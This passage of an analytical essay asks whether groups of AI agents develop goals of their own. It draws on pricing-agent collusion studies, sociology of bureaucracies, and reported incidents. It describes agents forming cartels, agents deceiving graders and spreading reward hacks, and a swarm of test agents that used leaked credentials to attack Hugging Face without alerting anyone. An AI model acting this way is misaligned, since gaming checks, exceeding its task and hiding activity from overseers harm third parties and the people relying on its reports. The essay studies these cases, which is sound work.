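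The experimenters compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the other said that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A seller choosing between the two would have little reason to expect such a difference.

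The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5 percent of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

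The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker than the evidence that Calvano's programs do. It comes from ordinary play rather than forced price cuts, and the response was small. An agent whose rival had charged $1 less tended to charge about 10 cents less in the next period under the first set of instructions, and about 2 cents less under the second.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was $1.79. The average profit corresponded to a Δ of 43 percent, lower than for the Q-learning programs but well above the competitive level.

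Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of several products to supply, and they divided the products between them.

Some experiments have let the sellers talk. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods for ten rounds and broadcast a short message each round. Every item cost 10 to produce, and the cheapest seller won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the agents were also told to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. Rising prices also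 don't show that the agents would have punished a price cut.

Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a similar game and told each to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". This was an explicit cartel, which competition authorities already know how to recognize. Fish and colleagues mention another case, in which Andon Labs (2026) let language models running simulated vending businesses communicate with each other, and the models used this to collude.

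When Anthropic's agents had no direct way to communicate, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost. Competing sellers of identical goods also match prices, and copies of one model may choose the same price for no strategic reason. The agreed price floors are therefore much clearer evidence of collusion than the matching.

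### Slow learning, poor exploration and unlike sellers

Calvano's programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. If a shop changed its prices once an hour, that would take 97 years. The programs began to raise prices much earlier, and some online sellers can change prices far more often, but few markets would stay the same for long enough. This was a good reason to doubt that the result would matter in practice. That doubt applies much less to language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods because they had already learned a good deal about pricing.

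Another objection is that the programs charge high prices because they explore badly. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied pricing algorithms that may charge high prices for this reason. Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that those algorithms explored mechanically, whereas algorithms that explore at random learn to collude in the full sense. The forced price cuts support this reply for the programs in the 2020 study, but other programs would have to be tested separately.

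Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe a case where exploration may well have kept prices high. They tested seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in every pairing. The sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper one took the whole market. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was an algorithm called UCB, which favors options it has tried less often. When two copies of UCB competed, their prices stayed 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest allowed price.

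UCB learns only from its own profits and has no rule for responding to its rival's last price. Two copies plausibly keep prices high because they explore in step, so neither learns what it would earn by charging less than the other. If so, the high price is a side effect of the copies behaving identically, and it might collapse if one tried a lower price at the right moment.

The results also depend on how alike the sellers are. In the standard theory, a seller who undercuts gains now and loses later, so an impatient seller is harder to deter. Suppose a rival would punish undercutting forever. If a seller earns C per period by colluding, D in the period when it undercuts and N per period afterward, colluding pays only if:

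δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

For the two shops, with C = $100, D = $140 and N = $80, profit tomorrow must count for at least two thirds as much as profit today. If either shop falls below this threshold, the arrangement breaks.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this and other differences with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
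|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| One agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
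| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers reduced prices, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, which may have made coordination easier. The effect of patience may depend on how the instructions express it. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits to later ones, prices hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

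Adding sellers hindered collusion less among Q-learning programs, whose Δ fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Additional sellers usually seem to make tacit collusion harder, though a market with four sellers may still be far from competitive.

Sellers using the same model can behave differently depending on how their owners set it up. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, prices stayed high when language models saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price each period. Prices moved toward the competitive level when the models saw only a summary of their own results and assigned probabilities to a range of prices for the next 25 periods. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high and the other repeatedly charged slightly less. Both prices stayed above cost, although the sellers had no common price and never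 settled into a steady state.

This fragility is only partly reassuring. Variety among firms usually lowers prices, but not always to competitive levels, and it may not last. If several firms buy the same successful pricing service, they will lose some of the differences that Keppo and colleagues found protective. The German study found higher margins only where all the local stations had adopted pricing software, which fits this concern, although the stations may have used different products.

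### Whose goal is the high price?

Every seller in these experiments already had the goal of making money, so that goal didn't emerge from the group. People who find the result surprising may be surprised only by how well the programs pursued it. The high prices, however, did depend on the group. No program had instructions to protect its rival's profit, and none could have kept prices high alone, because a rival that kept undercutting it would have taken many of its customers.

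In Calvano's results, a colluding pair behaves more like two sellers that each protect their own profit than like one agent pursuing the highest total profit. If one owner controlled both sellers and one of them cut its price by mistake, the owner would correct the mistake, but the pair instead goes through several periods of lower profits. A single owner would also shift sales toward whichever seller had lower costs, but the programs divided the gains in a way that favored the seller with higher costs, which reduced the total. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, Δ was 71 percent instead of 85 percent. Treating the pair as having a group goal therefore doesn't improve our predictions.

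Even so, this is more than the optimization pressure that sends drivers onto a congested road. Each colluding program makes it costly for the other to leave the arrangement, whereas a driver who chooses another route faces no retaliation. Suppose two wholesalers' programs in the rural food trade have learned to collude, and the council pays one wholesaler to cut its prices for a week. The other program might cut its prices too, and both might return to the old level once the payment ended. Calvano and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they forced a program to undercut for five periods instead of one.

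This is resistance to a member that leaves the arrangement, not to people who want to end it. If the council could hide each wholesaler's prices from the other's program, a Q-learning program couldn't look for them elsewhere. An agent with a language model and internet access might be able to. Anthropic's agents used the public board when they had no private channel, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it removed the channel during a game or started new games without one. The agents showed that they could find another way to keep their prices up only if they lost the channel partway through a game.

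## What firms and bureaucracies show about goals nobody chose

The pricing agents pursued profit because their owners told them to, but human organizations sometimes drift toward aims nobody gave them, such as prolonging their own existence, enlarging their budgets or enforcing a rule that no longer serves a purpose. Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organization's rules, measures or survival replace its official purpose.

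Researchers have studied how organizations drift toward goals nobody chose for more than a century, so firms and bureaucracies are the best-documented precedent for a group of AI systems with an aim of its own. How far the precedent applies depends on what causes the drift. AI agents may be largely immune if the cause is officials' careers and salaries, but they may be as prone to it as people are if the cause is written rules, dependence on outsiders or selection.

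### Leaders who stop answering to their members

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why parties and unions founded on equality ended up under the control of a few officials. He had belonged to the German Social Democrats from 1902 to 1907. They were the first socialist party with a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

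At first, members controlled their delegates closely. In Italian farm workers' leagues, a negotiator couldn't discuss wages with employers until every member had signed a written authorization. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot. But thousands of members can't settle every question together, and the work soon required people who understood law, administration and public speaking. The German party and unions trained such people at a school in Berlin. Of 141 students whose careers Michels reports, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labor.

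Members now saw only summary reports, and their control over the leaders became "purely fictitious". Officials began to regard their posts as theirs by right. Because they owed their income and standing to the party, they had reason to avoid anything that might provoke the state into suppressing it. Michels concluded that the organization had turned from a means into an end, and he called the tendency toward rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy".

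The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* notes that critics doubt the tendency toward oligarchy is universal or inevitable. The best-known exception is the American printers' union, where Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues found in the 1950s that two organized parties regularly replaced each other in office through elections.

Delegation and expert knowledge could loosen people's control over AI agents even if no agent is ambitious. An engineer who runs 500 agents can't read all their messages, so he will rely on a coordinating agent's summaries, much as party members relied on reports. The other agents may also defer to a leader more than they should. When Huang and colleagues marked one agent in a group as an authority, agents later in the chain consistently abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position.

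Unlike an official, a coordinating agent in such a group gains nothing by staying in charge if its goal ends with its task. Its successor can also read everything it wrote, whereas a party secretary takes much of his knowledge with him when he leaves. People could therefore lose track of what the agents are doing even if no leader entrenches itself. They could easily replace the coordinator, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong.

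### Rules that become ends

Robert Merton described goal displacement in a 1940 essay that he later included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Large organizations need their officials to behave predictably, so managers instill more devotion to the rules than the work requires, just as engineers design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even where this defeats the purpose.

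Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau decided that his trip to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, although he had traveled on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. Officials said they had no authority to treat the expedition's base as American soil. They were following their rules, and the decision did not require anyone to wish Balchen ill.

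Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension make officials cautious. Because they rarely compete with each other for promotion, they also develop a loyalty to one another that can lead them to resist outsiders. Merton repeats a report that officials who felt slighted by a newly elected superior would withhold information from him, or bring him more documents than he could sign. He thinks pride in their craft might explain this resistance better than their material interests.

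Training AI agents to follow instructions may be enough to make them rigid, even without incentives such as pensions. In some of Huang's experiments, agents kept following outdated or unsafe instructions after conditions had changed, when they should have asked for clarification. Groups did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. They could follow clear instructions and improvise around very vague ones, but with partial instructions their improvisations clashed with their assigned roles. Sharing rewards across the group while penalizing idle agents made some agents too flexible, and they abandoned their roles.

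An official who values a rule for its own sake will defend it, while an agent that only follows a stored instruction should drop it once somebody changes the text. But it is hard to find every copy of the instruction. Suppose an agent writes in a shared file that a finance agent must approve all payments, and other agents copy this into their own notes. If the company later retires the finance agent, some suppliers may go unpaid until engineers correct all the notes.

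Agents may also have a counterpart to loyalty. In an opinion piece, *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a tribe. They created identity badges, and some committed to using their own computing budgets for risky experiments that wouldn't benefit them individually. But there are simpler explanations. Badges help agents tell real messages from forged ones. An agent stuck on an impossible task also loses little by using the rest of its budget, and the one that persuaded the others argued that they had "nothing left to lose".

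### Aims that come from allies or from success

An organization can also take on the aims of those it depends on. Philip Selznick described this in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government created in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and develop a poor region. To win local support, the Authority's leaders left much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers. The Authority then sided with these allies against federal agencies that helped poorer farmers. It also gave up its policy of publicly owning a wide strip of land around its reservoirs. Selznick used the term co-optation for bringing outsiders into an organization's decisions to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

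This mechanism depends on a need for support, and AI agents can need support without caring about their own future. Suppose the council in the rural food trade runs delivery agents that can't plan a route without stock data from the largest wholesaler. If the wholesaler's program sends the data promptly only when the routes suit the wholesaler's depots, the council's agents will complete more deliveries by choosing those routes. Over time, a service for remote villages could come to serve the wholesaler, even though the council hadn't changed its instructions.

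The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio, faced a different problem after it succeeded. By 1955 it had a vaccine and a large organization with no disease left to fight. David Sills studied its volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation faced the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job.

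The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, considered several answers. In a Columbia University oral history, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that he spoke of turning to mental health on the day he announced the vaccine's success. He eventually chose arthritis and birth defects, and she didn't know why. Dron (2025) shows that the campaign against birth defects relied on the volunteers, fund-raising and marketing methods the foundation had developed for polio. The foundation, now called the March of Dimes, still works to improve the health of mothers and children, according to VCU Libraries.

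The foundation had largely achieved its original purpose before it took up a new one, so the new purpose didn't displace the old. The foundation also made the change openly, since O'Connor discussed it in public and donors could have stopped giving. Even so, the organization's existing abilities made some new causes more attractive than others.

A group of moderately agentic systems wouldn't look for a new cause, because each agent stops when it finishes its task, but the group's owners might. A company that has paid in advance for a thousand agents' computing time has good reason to find them more work. It could also delegate the search by telling the agents to look for something useful whenever their queue is empty. The group would then keep acquiring new aims, and its tools and data would influence which ones it chose, much as the foundation's network of volunteers influenced its choice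 of a new cause.

### Budgets that grow beyond their purpose

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that officials try to enlarge their budgets because pay, reputation and power tend to grow with them. They can succeed because they know what their work costs, while the politicians who fund it mostly don't. In his model, officials offer a total amount of work for a total budget, and the politicians can only accept or refuse.

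Suppose a food inspectorate's inspections cost $60 each. The first is worth nearly $100 to the public, but the value of each further inspection falls steadily, to $60 for the 40th and $20 for the 80th. The public would do best with 40 inspections, since every later one costs more than it is worth. But 80 inspections are worth $60 each on average, so their total value just covers their cost. If the inspectorate offers 80 and politicians can only accept or refuse, they might accept. The inspectorate would then get twice the ideal budget, and the public would gain nothing overall.

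The model probably overstates officials' power, because politicians can commission audits and compare similar departments. Officials' pay also often depends only weakly on their department's budget. Niskanen himself later emphasized the part of the budget that officials can spend as they like more than he had before.

For AI agents, computing time is the obvious counterpart to a budget. If developers reward agents for completing tasks, and agents with more computing time complete more of them, training can teach agents to ask for more than they need, even if none of them cares about status. Huang and colleagues had several agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time and let them pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. In some runs, a few agents repeatedly captured the cheap supply, leaving others with slow or unaffordable service. These agents were dividing a fixed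 resource within the rules of a game, so the result doesn't show that a group would try to expand its total budget.

Owners of AI agents also have a remedy that legislatures lack. They can test whether a group needs all its computing time by giving identical copies of it the same work with half as much and comparing the results. In Niskanen's account, officials are powerful only because nobody can find out how small a budget they could manage with.

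### Firms that look as if they maximize profit

Selection can make a group appear to have an aim even if its members have no loyalty, ambition or even obedience. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. If the gas supplies then move to a different road, the travelers stranded there can set off again, and the traffic shifts although nobody has changed course. Similarly, firms that lose money go out of business, and the survivors can look as if they had planned for profit.

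Alchian showed that interviewing individual employers can miss a change across firms. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully says that he hasn't changed his balance of workers and machines. Firms with fewer workers per machine still have lower costs and so a better chance of surviving, and eventually the average firm uses fewer workers per machine. Similarly, an auditor who checked each AI agent separately could find that none had changed, even while customers' choices were changing which agents were in use.

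Selection carries over to AI more directly than the other mechanisms, as Hendrycks's argument about selection among AI agents suggests. Alchian thought that firms also copy habits they associate with success, so imitation plays the role of heredity. Companies can copy an AI agent's instructions and settings much more exactly than one firm can imitate another.

Selection does not reliably produce good maximizers, however. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, and trial and error may not take it far. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound. According to Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones, because each firm's profits depend on prices, and prices depend on which other firms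 are in the market.

Blume and Easley also describe Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's finding that the policies most likely to keep a firm in business aren't the ones that maximize expected profits for its owners. Suppose a firm has $3 million in reserve. Each year it gains $1 million with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise loses $1 million. If it keeps all its gains, its chance of ever going bankrupt is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30 percent. If it pays its owners everything above $3 million, a run of bad years is certain to bankrupt it eventually. After enough time, the only firms left from a large group like this would be ones that had withheld money from their owners.

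When budgets fell, groups of AI agents that happened to have kept spare computing time or money could likewise outlast groups that had given theirs up. Owners who notice this can prevent it, for instance by taking back unspent budgets and judging groups by what they deliver.

Some members of any large population will last a long time by luck, so a group's long survival doesn't prove that it aims to survive. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players' scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who finds a group of AI agents that has outlived many attempts to remove it should ask how many other groups were removed.

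### Do government agencies ever die?

If organizations had a strong drive to survive and the power to act on it, government agencies should almost never end. Many political scientists once believed this, and two counts of American federal agencies seem to give opposite answers. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed agencies created from 1946 onward:

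| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies followed | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 created between 1946 and 1997 |
| Agencies that ended | 27 by 1973 | 251 by the end of 1997 |
| Share that ended | 15% | 59% |
| Endings per 100 agencies per year | About 0.3 | About 3.8 |

Lewis's article gives the share of agencies that ended as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis also describes Kaufman's result as 27 out of 421, which makes agencies look even more durable. That total includes 246 newer agencies that Kaufman counted because they existed in 1973, so none of them could have ended by then.

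Several differences between the studies help explain the gap. Kaufman missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. He included only agencies within executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Many of his agencies had also survived their most dangerous years before 1923. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency begins. They argue that politicians wait to learn how an agency performs before ending it because they can't easily reverse the decision.

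The results also depend on how termination is defined. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis's count is the better measure of whether organizations survive, but it overstates how often government stops doing something.

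Outsiders often decide whether an agency survives. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Agencies created by law faced about half the risk of those created by executive order or similar action. Private firms don't seem to have higher death rates than agencies. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of many kinds of organization and found the highest average rates in the US federal government.

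These figures count against the idea that any large organization will defend itself successfully. Officials may want their agency to continue, but they lose if opponents gain enough power. Similarly, people could end a group of AI agents that resisted only weakly, if someone had the authority and a reason to do so. Engineers can also pause a group and keep its files, which removes one of the reasons politicians hesitate to close an agency. People would still hesitate to shut down the group if hospitals or shops depended on it.

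The Interstate Commerce Commission's successor also illustrates Critch's point that a process can outlast the agents that carry it out. We could count the hauliers' programs the council had banned and still know little about whether the villages were getting food.

### What copies, speed and records change

People's careers help cause organizations to drift from their original purpose, but they also limit how quickly this happens, because staff usually stay for years and some remember why a rule exists. If each AI agent works for an hour and leaves notes for its successor, a group goes through 720 generations in a month. An office whose staff changed every five years would take 3,600 years to go through that many. A small misreading of the original purpose could therefore spread through the group's notes before its owners held their next monthly review.

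Training may also make agents act as if they had interests of their own. If it rewards them for keeping a service running, they may learn to treat an interruption as a failure even when their owners have ordered it. They could then act like an official defending his department, although they would have no salary or status to lose.

Using copies of one model removes some of the variety that keeps human organizations flexible. A different clerk might have found a way to let Balchen's application through, but the copies would probably all have given him the same answer.

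But copies also allow experiments that Merton and Sills could never have tried, since nobody could rerun the polio foundation with and without a vaccine to see what its leaders would do. A company could run twenty identical groups of agents and tell half of them that their task was complete. If those groups stopped, they would pass a simple test of whether their aims end with their task. If they kept requesting computing time or extending the work, the company could change their rewards, notes and instructions one at a time to find the cause.

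## What groups of AI agents have done when left to interact

The most detailed record so far of what AI agents aim for together comes from an accident, although controlled experiments on identical groups would be the best way to find out. In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers July 7 to 13 and draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

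### How the agents organized themselves

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. This was impossible for many of the programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

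On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages in a software store shared with other agents, and it asked them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents were looking for a way to pass impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to deceive the program that scored them.

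About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task arrived with a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

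The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and only a file's owner was supposed to change certain files. In one team, a shared file vanished while its owner was silent. A teammate checked how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead, and another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

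Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing time left and persuaded them to try experiments that could end their runs. One agent promised to try an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the result could save hundreds of others, and the agent apparently carried out the experiment.

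On July 10, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet. Early the next day, it found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. In total, about 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined quickly, though some took part only briefly. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to.

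At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. By early that morning, all eleven agents it identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. The effort was pointless even by the agents' own standards, because most already had the code they needed and OpenAI's scorer didn't make the further check they were trying to get past.

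### A group goal, or a goal each member already had

The newsletter Contraptions describes a dispute between people who see the incident as the outbreak of a machine civilization and security skeptics who see badly isolated software and exposed passwords. Both could be partly right. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they worked together.

The agents may have done so because the group had acquired a goal of its own. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to seek access and information that might be useful to the group. One noted that it and the others had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. METR also saw no agents trying to benefit from the others' efforts while working only for themselves.

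Alternatively, the agents may have worked together because nearly all of them had arrived with the same goal and the same problem. METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
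| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Almost every agent was trying to learn something that would help it pass, while only about a fifth mentioned helping others. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. It also warns that the AI systems that read the transcripts often adopted the agents' point of view and may have overstated how well the agents coordinated.

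The sacrifices are harder to explain by self-interest, since an agent that cared only about its own score would keep even a 1 percent chance of passing. But very little concern for others would be enough to change this. Suppose an agent gives up its 1 percent chance to run an experiment that raises the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, it loses 0.01 passes and the others gain three, so the sacrifice makes sense if the agent gives another agent's success more than 1/300 of the weight it gives its own. Some agents did weigh their own chances against the benefit to others. One dropped a risky experiment minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own task outweighed what the others might learn.

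The group did compensate for disturbances, which is one of the four practical tests for a group goal. Two days after OpenAI unknowingly wiped the agents' earlier message board, they had a new one. But the founder of the main new board didn't know about any earlier one, so a new agent had the same idea rather than the group repairing its loss. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, some waited for the service to return and others went back to attacking OpenAI's own systems. An agent still trying to pass its own test might have done either.

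Nobody ran the second test, which would have changed the consequences of the agents' actions without changing their tasks. The coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack once its helpers found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to break into, which hints at what the test would have shown. OpenAI could test this better by running a similar group in secure isolation and truthfully telling half the agents that the scorer checks only the code. If those agents submitted the code and stopped, that would show that passing had been their goal. If they kept collecting credentials, they would probably be pursuing something else.

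Replacing members has had mixed results. The work continued after the coordinator changed, but the successor had the same task as the founder and so the same reasons to continue. The sudden stop on July 12 doesn't show whether the attack depended on its leaders, because so many of the other agents stopped too. New agents can continue a group's work without inheriting its aim, by using the tools it left behind. According to METR, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its method of signing messages. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that during a separate evaluation, agents that had taken no part in the attack found keys left by the swarm and used them to gain control of an OpenAI computing cluster.

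The fourth test compares predictions. If we assume only that each agent wanted to pass, we can predict which agents would stay on the board and what they would work on, and explain why most would join the attack. To predict the sacrifices as well, we have to assume that each agent was also somewhat inclined to help its peers, and there is separate evidence that agents have this inclination. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model, and thinks the habit grew out of training on tasks where agents were supposed to cooperate. In another case, reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board while they were supposed to be retrieving information from the web. Once we include this inclination, assuming a group goal adds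 little to the prediction, so I do not treat the July swarm as a clear case of collective agency.

The incident is also poor evidence about weak agents. About 95 percent of the participants ran on an internal research model that METR calls "highly-persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible, and that training had reinforced the model's habit of probing the systems around it. The agents may well have had goals that ended with their tasks, which would make the agents moderately agentic, but they pursued those goals for days with great skill. A less persistent agent might have accepted that its task was impossible before it found the board.

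### Cheating and resistance among 100 mathematicians

OpenAI's agents had to build their own means of communication, whereas researchers at Google DeepMind gave theirs several from the start. In a study published in September 2026, the researchers had 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 unproved mathematical statements. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a library to which the system automatically added every proof that the grading program accepted. The researchers told the agents that cheating was forbidden and would earn no credit, but only the grading program enforced this.

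In the first hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading program that let it pass off false proofs as real ones. The library published its accepted proofs, other agents worked out the method from them, and within half an hour the swarm had "solved" the other 34 problems. The agents fell into four groups:

| Behavior | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
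| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Reported or resisted the cheating | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

A group goal explains the cheating badly, because more agents opposed it than took part. The cheaters didn't need to cooperate. Each problem belonged permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so they were racing each other as well as the honest agents. An agent that wanted credit and saw the problems running out had a reason to cheat faster, whatever the group as a whole was doing. The agents also split into opposing camps even though all 100 ran on the same model, each with its own mathematical persona, which shows the limits of treating copies as one decision-maker.

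The agents that resisted look more like a group with a shared aim. They audited the library, warned others, organized a boycott, and asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. One confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and reported it. Their complaints went to an address nobody monitored, so we don't know whether they would have stopped once the flaw was fixed or found something else to police. The Indian Express points out that they used the same open channels that had spread the cheating. OpenAI's agents almost never considered telling a person, and a few of those that did saw no way to do it. The models, tasks and instructions also differed, so we can't attribute the difference in behavior to the channels alone.

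The Next Web reports that the cheating appeared again in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But runs of the same model under the same rules can produce the same result even if no group has an aim that carries over from one run to the next.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, came closer to a controlled test by giving agents programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was wrong, so that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the faulty check, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Among agents running gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent cheated when working alone, and 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

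In further experiments, Vaid connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. The cheating spread even though nothing in these networks marked it as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. The networks didn't compensate for the warnings, as a group determined to cheat might have by discrediting them or finding a less noticeable way to pass.

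The cheating also mostly stopped when the problem or the agents changed. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. That is close to what we would expect if the tendency to cheat came from an agent's recent experience and the group had no aim of its own to pass on.

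Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty check every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it begins. Some agents cheated without a planted example, including 30 of 68 that worked alone but had read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible checks.

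### Searching together and building together

In the experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, groups succeeded or failed largely according to how much their members depended on each other's work. Forty-five agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had a shared forum and identical instructions, reviewed each other's findings and built their own tools, and some came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently on parts of the code it had chosen for them:

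| | Coordinating swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned core directories |

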